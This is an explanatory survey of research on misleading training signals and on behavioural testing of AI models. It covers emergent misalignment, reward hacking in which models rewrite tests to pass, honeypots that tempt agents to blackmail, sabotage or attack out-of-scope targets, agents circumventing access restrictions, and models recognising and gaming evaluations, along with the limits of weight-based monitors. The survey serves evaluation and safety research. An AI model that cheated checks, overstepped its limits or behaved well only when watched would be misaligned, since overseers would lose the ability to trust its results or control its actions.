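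Even a good score on the reserved facts can mislead. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added training questions that used each reserved fact as the second step. Accuracy on questions combining two reserved facts still rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the network did not find its answers by first working out the linking entity ("Michelle" in the example).

The difference mattered when He and colleagues taught the network 2,000 new facts. It memorized them but could not combine them with old ones. Networks that had learned to find the linking entity could immediately use a new fact in the first step, but they also failed when the second step required a new fact. The researchers call the first case "fake grokking" and acknowledge that they explored only a few ways of producing it.

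### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An agent that learns the wrong rule may pursue the wrong goal competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

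When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To test whether it was heading for the wall there, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to keep moving right. They call this goal misgeneralization: in a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal other than the one it was trained on.

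A raw success rate can make an agent that learned the wrong rule look partly successful. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could simply reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

As with stars and moons, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so reward can't favour one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) extends this to training sets that contain a few situations where the two goals differ. If these are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal still earns nearly the maximum average reward. In CoinRun, however, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

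An agent's goals can also depend on earlier stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, and retrained most of them on a second object. When the agents then chose between pairs of objects, their choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer earned a reward.

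Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin would hardly have changed that state.

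## Weight signals during the fine-tuning of language models

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights and learned one small task. Large language models often acquire new behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already capable model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have found training transitions during fine-tuning too, and some have suggested that these transitions mark the moment when a model becomes harmful.

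### Adapters and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the matrices, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. If W is an original matrix, the fine-tuned model uses

W + s × BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter has only 10,240. They form one column, b, and one row, a. The adapter multiplies the input by a to get a single number, then adds that multiple of b to the output. It can therefore push the output only along the line of b, which makes its direction easy to follow during training.

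Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may start praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues judged 20% of answers to eight selected questions misaligned, and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

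An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. If the test consisted of further examples of insecure code, a good score would show only that the model had learned to write such code.

### A turn in the adapter's path

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a transition in rank-1 adapters. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on their work, the adapters in several model families and sizes learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

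The signal was a turn in the path of the adapter's vectors. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, adopted the same measure and describe how to calculate it. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, then

turn at step t = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The local cosine similarity is −1 on a straight path, because the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of the current one. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and +1 if the vector reverses direction. For example, a vector that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0) gives −1, but if its last move is to (1, 1) instead, it gives 0. A peak in this similarity means that the adapter has changed direction.

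The measure would give the same readings if every vector in a run had the opposite sign. An adapter that turned towards harmful answers could therefore produce the same peak as one that turned towards helpful answers.

Turner and colleagues also saw a peak in the gradient norm. The accompanying behavioural test uses the eight questions from the original work. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

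This cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden, as in the five-digit arithmetic example. The judge in Nadaf's experiments used only about ten different scores, so the share of answers below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

Behaviour may also change at a different time from the weights. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. The paper proposes that the delay follows the norm-hierarchy law, but does not derive bounds for fine-tuning. That law fitted the border experiment poorly, so this is only a conjecture.

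### Cycles of harmful and harmless advice

Rao and colleagues tested whether the signals would reappear if a model became misaligned, recovered and became misaligned again. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In some runs they trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. In others they started with safe answers, switched to risky ones and then returned to safe ones. They ran the experiment with a single rank-1 adapter and with larger rank-32 adapters throughout the model. During training they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions.

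Misaligned answers became much more common soon after the model began training on risky advice. The model then seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed.

Rao and colleagues found no consistent match between how sharply the rank-1 adapter turned and the rate of misaligned answers. Its turning peaked at about step 200 of the first phase. In the later phases there was no similar peak, and the rate of turning rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm did not match the rate of misaligned answers either. It was lower during safe training and, apart from a peak at about step 200 that the researchers call spurious, it jumped mainly when they switched datasets, a change they already knew about.

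The quick recovery was largely due to a difference in answer length. The safe answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign a recovered model again. Nadaf points out that equalizing the lengths removed the model's apparent immunity to further risky training but did not remove the misalignment itself.

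These results weaken the case for using the adapter's turn as an alarm, but they do not refute the original finding. Turner and colleagues studied models becoming misaligned for the first time, and Rao and colleagues did see a turn in that phase. When the later phases begin, the adapter already has a direction, so shrinking or lengthening its vector could change the model's behaviour without any turn.

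The comparison with behaviour also has gaps. Rao and colleagues compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 runs. If the adapter readings come from the runs with unequal answer lengths, the model stayed aligned in the third phase, so under the original claim there should be no peak there. The second phase is a clearer mismatch because behaviour changed abruptly without a peak. But the recovery was visible by step 5, and a measure that compares positions five steps before and after could easily miss it.

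The method of fine-tuning can affect what a model learns from the same data. Drake and Eberstadt, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways, starting from the same weights. Rank-32 adapters produced broad misalignment, while full fine-tuning did not. A weight signal validated only on adapters may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning.

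### What the size of a weight change shows

A simpler signal is the norm of BA, the adapter's change to the weights. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether this norm could reveal what a model had learned. The main experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair. Paul reversed the preferences, so that some adapters learned to prefer the more harmful answer and others the less helpful one. All other settings were the same.

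After the same number of steps, the two kinds of adapter had the same norms. In a preliminary test on six adapters, a classifier that used only norms separated the two kinds worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.275. A classifier that used the shape of the spectrum, such as how evenly the singular values were spread, separated them perfectly. In an earlier pilot study, the norm and two other summary measures were within 4% of the average for harmless adapters after 600 steps of harmful training, even though the difference in behaviour was largest at that point.

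The norm was informative once Paul knew what kind of training an adapter had received. Among adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, those with larger norms complied with more harmful requests, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The norm tracked the amount of training, which is a good guide to severity if one already knows the training was harmful.

More detailed weight measurements can do better. Paul's main experiment also measured the directions of the weight changes, and its classifier separated every pair of training types perfectly, though the test set had only two to five adapters of each type. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the leading singular directions of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights correspond to newly acquired behaviours. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting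 Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Using 20 spectral statistics per adapter, they distinguished poisoned adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy in three model families.

These results show that the weights contain much more information than their norm does. But both classifiers were trained on adapters whose training the researchers knew, and may fail on other kinds. When Paul applied a classifier trained on adapters from preference optimization to adapters made by a different method, it rated every new adapter healthier than every preference-trained one. The test was not entirely fair, because models with the new adapters produced only incoherent text.

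The most direct comparison for a monitoring system comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved copies during training. A copy counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They calibrated an alarm for each signal on four datasets and tested it on 468 copies from three others, of which 217 were dangerous:

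| Signal | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall norm of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Norm of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Movement of the activations along seven directions for traits such as honesty | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The overall norm missed about half of the dangerous copies. Using a separate norm for each layer cut the misses by about two thirds, so compressing the adapter into one number caused much of the failure. The best signal used activations and relied on directions that the researchers had chosen as relevant to alignment.

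Harmless fine-tuning can also shift a model's activations substantially. In a separate test, Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. In two of the models, the harmless answers shifted the activations along the seven directions about 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. But across all four models, misalignment reached 7.4% to 26.4% after training on dangerous answers and stayed below 0.5% after training on harmless ones.

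Even the best alarm gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same saved copy as the crossing in 16, and afterwards in four. Calibrating it also required behavioural test results. On a larger Qwen model, an alarm calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous copy, and recalibrating it on the larger model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the alarm to decide when to run behavioural tests, since it takes little compute.

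### Two changes with the same norm

Nadaf compared two changes of exactly the same size. The changes were to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations, not its weights, and involved no fine-tuning. The experiment went as follows:

1. The model reads the same text twice, once after a description of its writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. The leading pattern in the differences between the activations gives a "persona" direction.
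2. While the model answers new questions, the program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at every token in layers 18, 24 and 30, out of 48.
3. The control adds a random direction of the same length at the same places.

Nadaf measured the dose relative to the typical length of the activation vector at each layer. At a dose of 30%, the added vector is 0.3 times that length. Each dose produced 700 answers per direction:

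| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction | Coherent answers, persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% |

At a dose of 30%, the persona direction made 45.4% of answers misaligned, while the random direction made none misaligned. An observer who knew only the size of the added vector could not have told the two cases apart. At a dose of 50%, the misalignment rate fell because most answers were incoherent and so could not count as misaligned.

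The control used only one random direction. A random direction in 5,120 dimensions probably has little to do with anything the model represents, so a meaningful but harmless direction, such as one for formal writing, would have been a harder test. The experiment also used only one model.

The result also does not provide a simple way to detect misalignment in the weights. Nadaf looked for the persona direction in the weight changes of models that fine-tuning had made misaligned, and found that it matched only about 0.3% of the total change. Removing the matching part did not reduce the misalignment. A direction that strongly affects behaviour when added to the activations may therefore be barely visible in the weights.

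### When the harmful solution is easier to learn

Models trained only on harmful financial advice tend to become broadly harmful, though they could learn to give bad advice about finance and behave normally otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability.

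A simplified rank-1 adapter shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's activations contain just two numbers, one for whether a question asks for advice and one for whether it is about finance. A financial question gives (2, 1) and a medical question gives (2, 0). To fit the training examples, the adapter must push financial answers towards harm with a strength of 1, which requires

2a₁ + a₂ = 1

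where a₁ and a₂ are the two entries of the adapter's row. Two of the solutions are:

| Adapter row | Norm | Push on financial questions | Push on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), the solution with the smallest norm | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), the narrow solution | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The broad solution has a smaller norm because it uses the strong signal that all advice questions share. The narrow solution has to rely on a weaker signal instead. Both fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay would favour the broad solution, which also harms people who ask medical questions.

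In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the activations for each test question were from those for the training questions, before any harmful fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training data later received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Training examples written as code led to about half as much misalignment on average as examples with the same content written as advice.

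Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, trying to reach a less harmful solution. A run was meaningfully better aligned than another only if it fitted the training data less well. In most of their experiments, a lower training loss went with more misalignment. They acknowledge that the schedules may have led to the same solution each time, or to several solutions with the same problem.

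This undermines the idea that a lower-norm solution is more likely to be the right one. In modular addition, weight decay helps a network find a rule that generalizes beyond its training examples, as researchers want. A model trained on harmful financial advice also generalizes beyond its examples, but that makes it worse. A low norm may indicate that a solution uses the model's existing representations efficiently, but whether the solution is the intended one depends on the training data and what the developers wanted.

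The activation signals also depend on the data. Li and colleagues calculated a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

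### Rising reward for the wrong behaviour

Reward in reinforcement learning is also an observable quantity, which a program computes from the model's outputs. Developers usually take rising reward as a sign of progress, but it can rise because the model has found a way to earn it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes reward hacking easy to measure. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and write the expression into a program file. A second file tests the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the problem or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers also computed a true reward by checking each answer against the original problem, but they did not use it in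 training.

Researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. All these solutions had passed the tests, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them. Several of the fine-tuned models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and in the worst cases the training reward rose while the true reward collapsed. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, never cheated much.

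Cheating in training can also lead to misbehaviour in other settings. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained models in coding environments like those the company uses for its products. Models that learned reward hacks there became misaligned on unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

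Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open-weight models. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0%, mostly because they misbehaved 65% and 39% of the time on one test about framing a colleague. Two runs of a 32-billion-parameter model averaged only about 6%. Learning to cheat therefore did not reliably predict how a model would behave elsewhere, which required separate tests.

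The countdown task also shows that reward based on test results can rank a model that cheats above one that hardly does. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that cheated most, did so on 96% of problems in the final evaluation, so it passed the tests on at least that many. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of problems.

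## Behavioural tests that can tell the intended rule from its rivals

Khalifa and colleagues could expose cheating on the countdown task because they checked every answer against the original problem, not just against tests the model could rewrite. A behavioural test can separate the intended rule from a rival only if it includes inputs on which the two rules give different answers. Such inputs form a conflict set. Examples are the photographs without coloured borders and the Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds.

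### Building a conflict set

Designing a behavioural test starts with writing down the intended behaviour. For addition modulo 97, one line is enough: add the two numbers, and subtract 97 if the result is 97 or more. The test's answer key should come from this statement, not from the script that labelled the training data, because a test that reused a faulty script would miss the script's errors.

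Next, the tester lists rival rules that fit the training examples about as well as the intended one. Suppose again that the network trained only on pairs with sums below 97. Some plausible rivals are:

| Rival rule | Answer to 60 + 60 (the intended answer is 23) | Where it conflicts with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 96 | 96 | All 4,656 pairs with sums above 96 |
| Wrap around, but subtract 96 instead of 97 | 24 | The same 4,656 pairs |
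| Look up the training pairs and guess the rest | Unpredictable | Nearly all pairs outside the training set |

It helps to record which rule each answer matches, not just whether it is right. The choice of inputs also matters. For 96 + 96, the intended answer is 95, but the first two rivals both give 96, so this pair can't tell those two rivals apart.

An answer that matches no listed rule may mean that the tester has missed a rival, or that the network can't handle unfamiliar inputs. A control set of equally unfamiliar inputs for which the listed rules all give the same answer helps to distinguish these explanations. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran past it but still avoided obstacles, so a general loss of skill did not explain its behaviour.

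The tester then runs the conflict set on copies of the network saved before and after the transition. If the answer to 60 + 60 changes from an arbitrary number to 23, the network has moved towards the intended rule. If it changes to 96, the network has moved towards a rival. If no answers change, the transition probably involved something else.

Accuracy can hide a gradual shift from one rule to another, so a smoother score is useful too:

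margin = ln(probability of the intended answer) − ln(probability of the rival's answer)

Suppose the network first gives 23 a probability of 0.02 and 96 a probability of 0.6, so the margin is −3.4. If the probabilities later become 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is −0.4. The network is wrong both times, but the probability of the intended answer, 23, is now much closer to that of 96.

The last step is to repeat the test later in training, and always to include the copy that people will use. A network that passes once can later collapse or, as in Chou and Hoang's runs, return to a shortcut.

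If a developer tests several copies of a network and keeps whichever scores best, that score may be due to luck. Suppose 20 copies each fail on 1% of inputs, and each takes a different random test of 100 questions. Each copy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, so about seven of the 20 will get a perfect score. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen copy again on new questions.

### Testing every input

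For addition modulo 97, a tester can run all 9,409 pairs. A perfect score rules out every rival, including those nobody thought of, without any need for statistics.

Testing every input soon becomes impractical. Addition modulo 1,000,003 has about a trillion input pairs, which would take nearly 12 days to test at a million pairs per second. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) could receive about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. Testers therefore have to use a sample, which limits what they can conclude when they find no errors.

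### What no failures in n tests supports

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
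|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate below about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is that low, since that chance also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

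OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, contains an unusually large test of this kind. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own internal use, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had GPT-6 Astra produce the final turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor rated any misaligned behaviour for severity. It flagged 34 cases (0.063%) at level 3 or above, and none at level 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, and level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

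Applying the formula to level 4 gives an upper bound of about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. But this assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variants of each. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 variants of each of 30 scenarios, and a model always treats the variants of a scenario alike, there are really only 30 tests and the bound is 9.5%. More generally, with m variants per scenario and a correlation of r between their results,

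effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce those 3,000 tests to about 275, for a bound of roughly 1.1%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Suppose a model fails whenever an input contains a particular phrase, and one input in 10,000 contains it. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would miss the phrase 74% of the time. Users who discovered the phrase could still trigger the failure whenever they wanted. OpenAI similarly considers its coding simulation more useful for judging risk inside the company than for directly measuring safety outside it.

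A conflict set is good at revealing which rule a model follows, but it can't show how often the model will fail in use, because it deliberately contains many inputs that may be rare there. A developer who wants to know both also needs a random sample.

### Why an average hides failures

Suppose the script that generates the addition examples never pairs a number with itself. A network might then get every ordinary pair right and every double, such as 40 + 40, wrong. Of the 9,409 pairs in the full table, 97 are doubles, so the network's overall accuracy would be 98.97%. A random test of 100 pairs would contain no doubles about 35% of the time.

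Worst-group scoring, which reports the lowest score among the groups, gives this network zero if doubles are one of the groups.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra caused a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases overall, but made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the cases in that category. Giving it a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation cut the overall rate slightly, to 3.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell to 4.3%, while improper disclosure of data rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and became the worst category. That rise is too small to mean much unless the number of tests is known, but the overall rate alone would not have shown that the worst category might have changed.

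Worst-group scores have two statistical drawbacks. A model that passes all 30 tests in a group could still have a failure rate of nearly 10% there. And with many small groups, one is likely to look bad by chance. If a model fails on 2% of inputs in each of 20 groups, and each group contains 50 tests, there is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 6% or more. Testers can recheck the apparent worst group with new examples.

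A more basic problem with worst-group scoring is that someone has to think of the groups, which takes the same kind of imagination as listing rival rules. Nobody would score doubles separately, for example, without suspecting that they might matter.

### Conflict sets for language models

The intended behaviour of a language model is harder to write down than addition, but developers can specify it for one kind of decision at a time. For example, suppose an AI agent has to break into a test system to prove its skill at cybersecurity. The intended rule is to attack only the assigned target. A plausible rival is to attack whatever will produce a successful result. When the assigned target is easy, both rules lead to the same actions.

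OpenAI used a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, to distinguish the intended rule from its rivals. Its researchers took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. They hid a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which was easier to attack but outside the agent's assignment.

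GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. The earlier model's failures matter because a test that no model has failed might be too easy, and they show that this one can detect the rival rule.

But this conflict set covers only one kind of restriction. In another test, agents doing office tasks ran into barriers such as access-denied messages and were not supposed to look for a way around them. GPT-6 Astra looked for one in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stakes were mostly low, but GPT-6 Astra still circumvented many of these restrictions after leaving every honeypot alone. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on the honeypot does not show that the model would respect every limit on its authority.

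A rival can also be mundane, such as a rule based on answer length in the financial advice experiments. A conflict set for that case would include short safe answers and long risky ones.

### Training on the test, and separate audits

A conflict set loses much of its value if developers train a model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three honeypots. In each, a Claude model acted as an agent in a fictional company and could serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers mostly used models whose initial training took place before these scenarios were published, so those models could not have read about them.

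They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them:

| Training data | Average misalignment on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens, in which the model never takes the bait | 15% |
| A similar amount, with answers that more often explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the improved answers | About 1% |

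Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations, despite the strong results in the last two rows. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The training introduced a new rival rule, which is to behave well in situations that resemble these honeypots. This rule and the intended one predict the same behaviour on the test, so a good score is no longer evidence for one over the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differed in other ways.

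The team got better results from training data that looked quite different from the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice but takes no action itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved the honeypot score as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot examples, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. The honeypot score is more informative here because the model could not have passed just by imitating its training examples.

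A separate audit should therefore use different situations from the training data, not just different wording, and ideally have different authors. Developers should not repeatedly adjust the model in response to the audit's results. Small changes to a scenario can still be revealing. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name.

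Even a broad audit covers only a finite list of failures. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model with this ability could learn to follow the restrictions during tests and ignore them otherwise, a rival rule that is especially hard to exclude. Any input that the model recognizes as a test is outside the conflict set for this rival, because the intended rule and the rival both lead to good behaviour on that input.

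Suppose a model breaks restrictions 1% of the time, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes all 3,000 tests, a clean result is certain and provides no evidence about its behaviour in real use. If it recognizes 90% of them, only the other 300 provide evidence, and a clean result puts the upper bound on its failure rate in real use at about 1% instead of 0.1%. That bound also assumes that the unrecognized tests resemble real use.

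Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction in the full set. This is evidence that openly stated awareness did not produce the improvement.

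The measured rate can't rule out awareness that the models did not write down. The newsletter Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so the true rate may be higher. Transformer also quotes Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, which concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

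The problem has continued in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't show whether this is right, since they would look the same if the new model were equally well aligned or if it were worse but better at recognizing tests.

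Other companies' models have this ability too. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Recognising a test matters less if it doesn't change a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a honeypot task: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that sentence, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53%, down from 57%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

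Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other honeypots in peralice's collection, but it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A model that has learned to recognize honeypots may still exploit unplanned flaws, so tests based on real flaws are a useful complement to honeypots.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched.

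Models performed substantially better when told the correct purpose of a test and substantially worse when told an incorrect one. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

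This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at its purpose. But the two experiments used different tasks and models, so the explanation is uncertain.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test score too good or too bad. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and checking how easily another model can tell the tests from the real tasks. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real version from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. But the tested model may notice a difference that the judge misses. The most direct check is to compare the test results with decisions in actual use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

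### What a correct answer leaves out

Even an honest, representative test measures only a network's answers. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied how much such a test can miss, using networks with 30 million weights that ran each input through the same block of layers several times. The networks answered questions about an invented world where all the correct answers were known. Each question followed a chain of relations from one entity to another, like "who is the employer of Anna's sister?"

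One network received the questions as abstract symbols and another as English-like sentences. Training moved on to longer chains once held-out accuracy passed 95%. Learning three-step questions took 70 epochs (rounds of training) with symbols and 13,055 with sentences. Testing the finished networks on three-step questions would have shown that both passed, but not that one needed about 186 times as many epochs as the other.

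The test score on four-step questions also gave no warning that the sentence network was about to learn to answer them. During those 13,055 epochs, the network never answered more than three of the 40 questions correctly, and it ended the period with none correct. It then learned to answer them in eight epochs.

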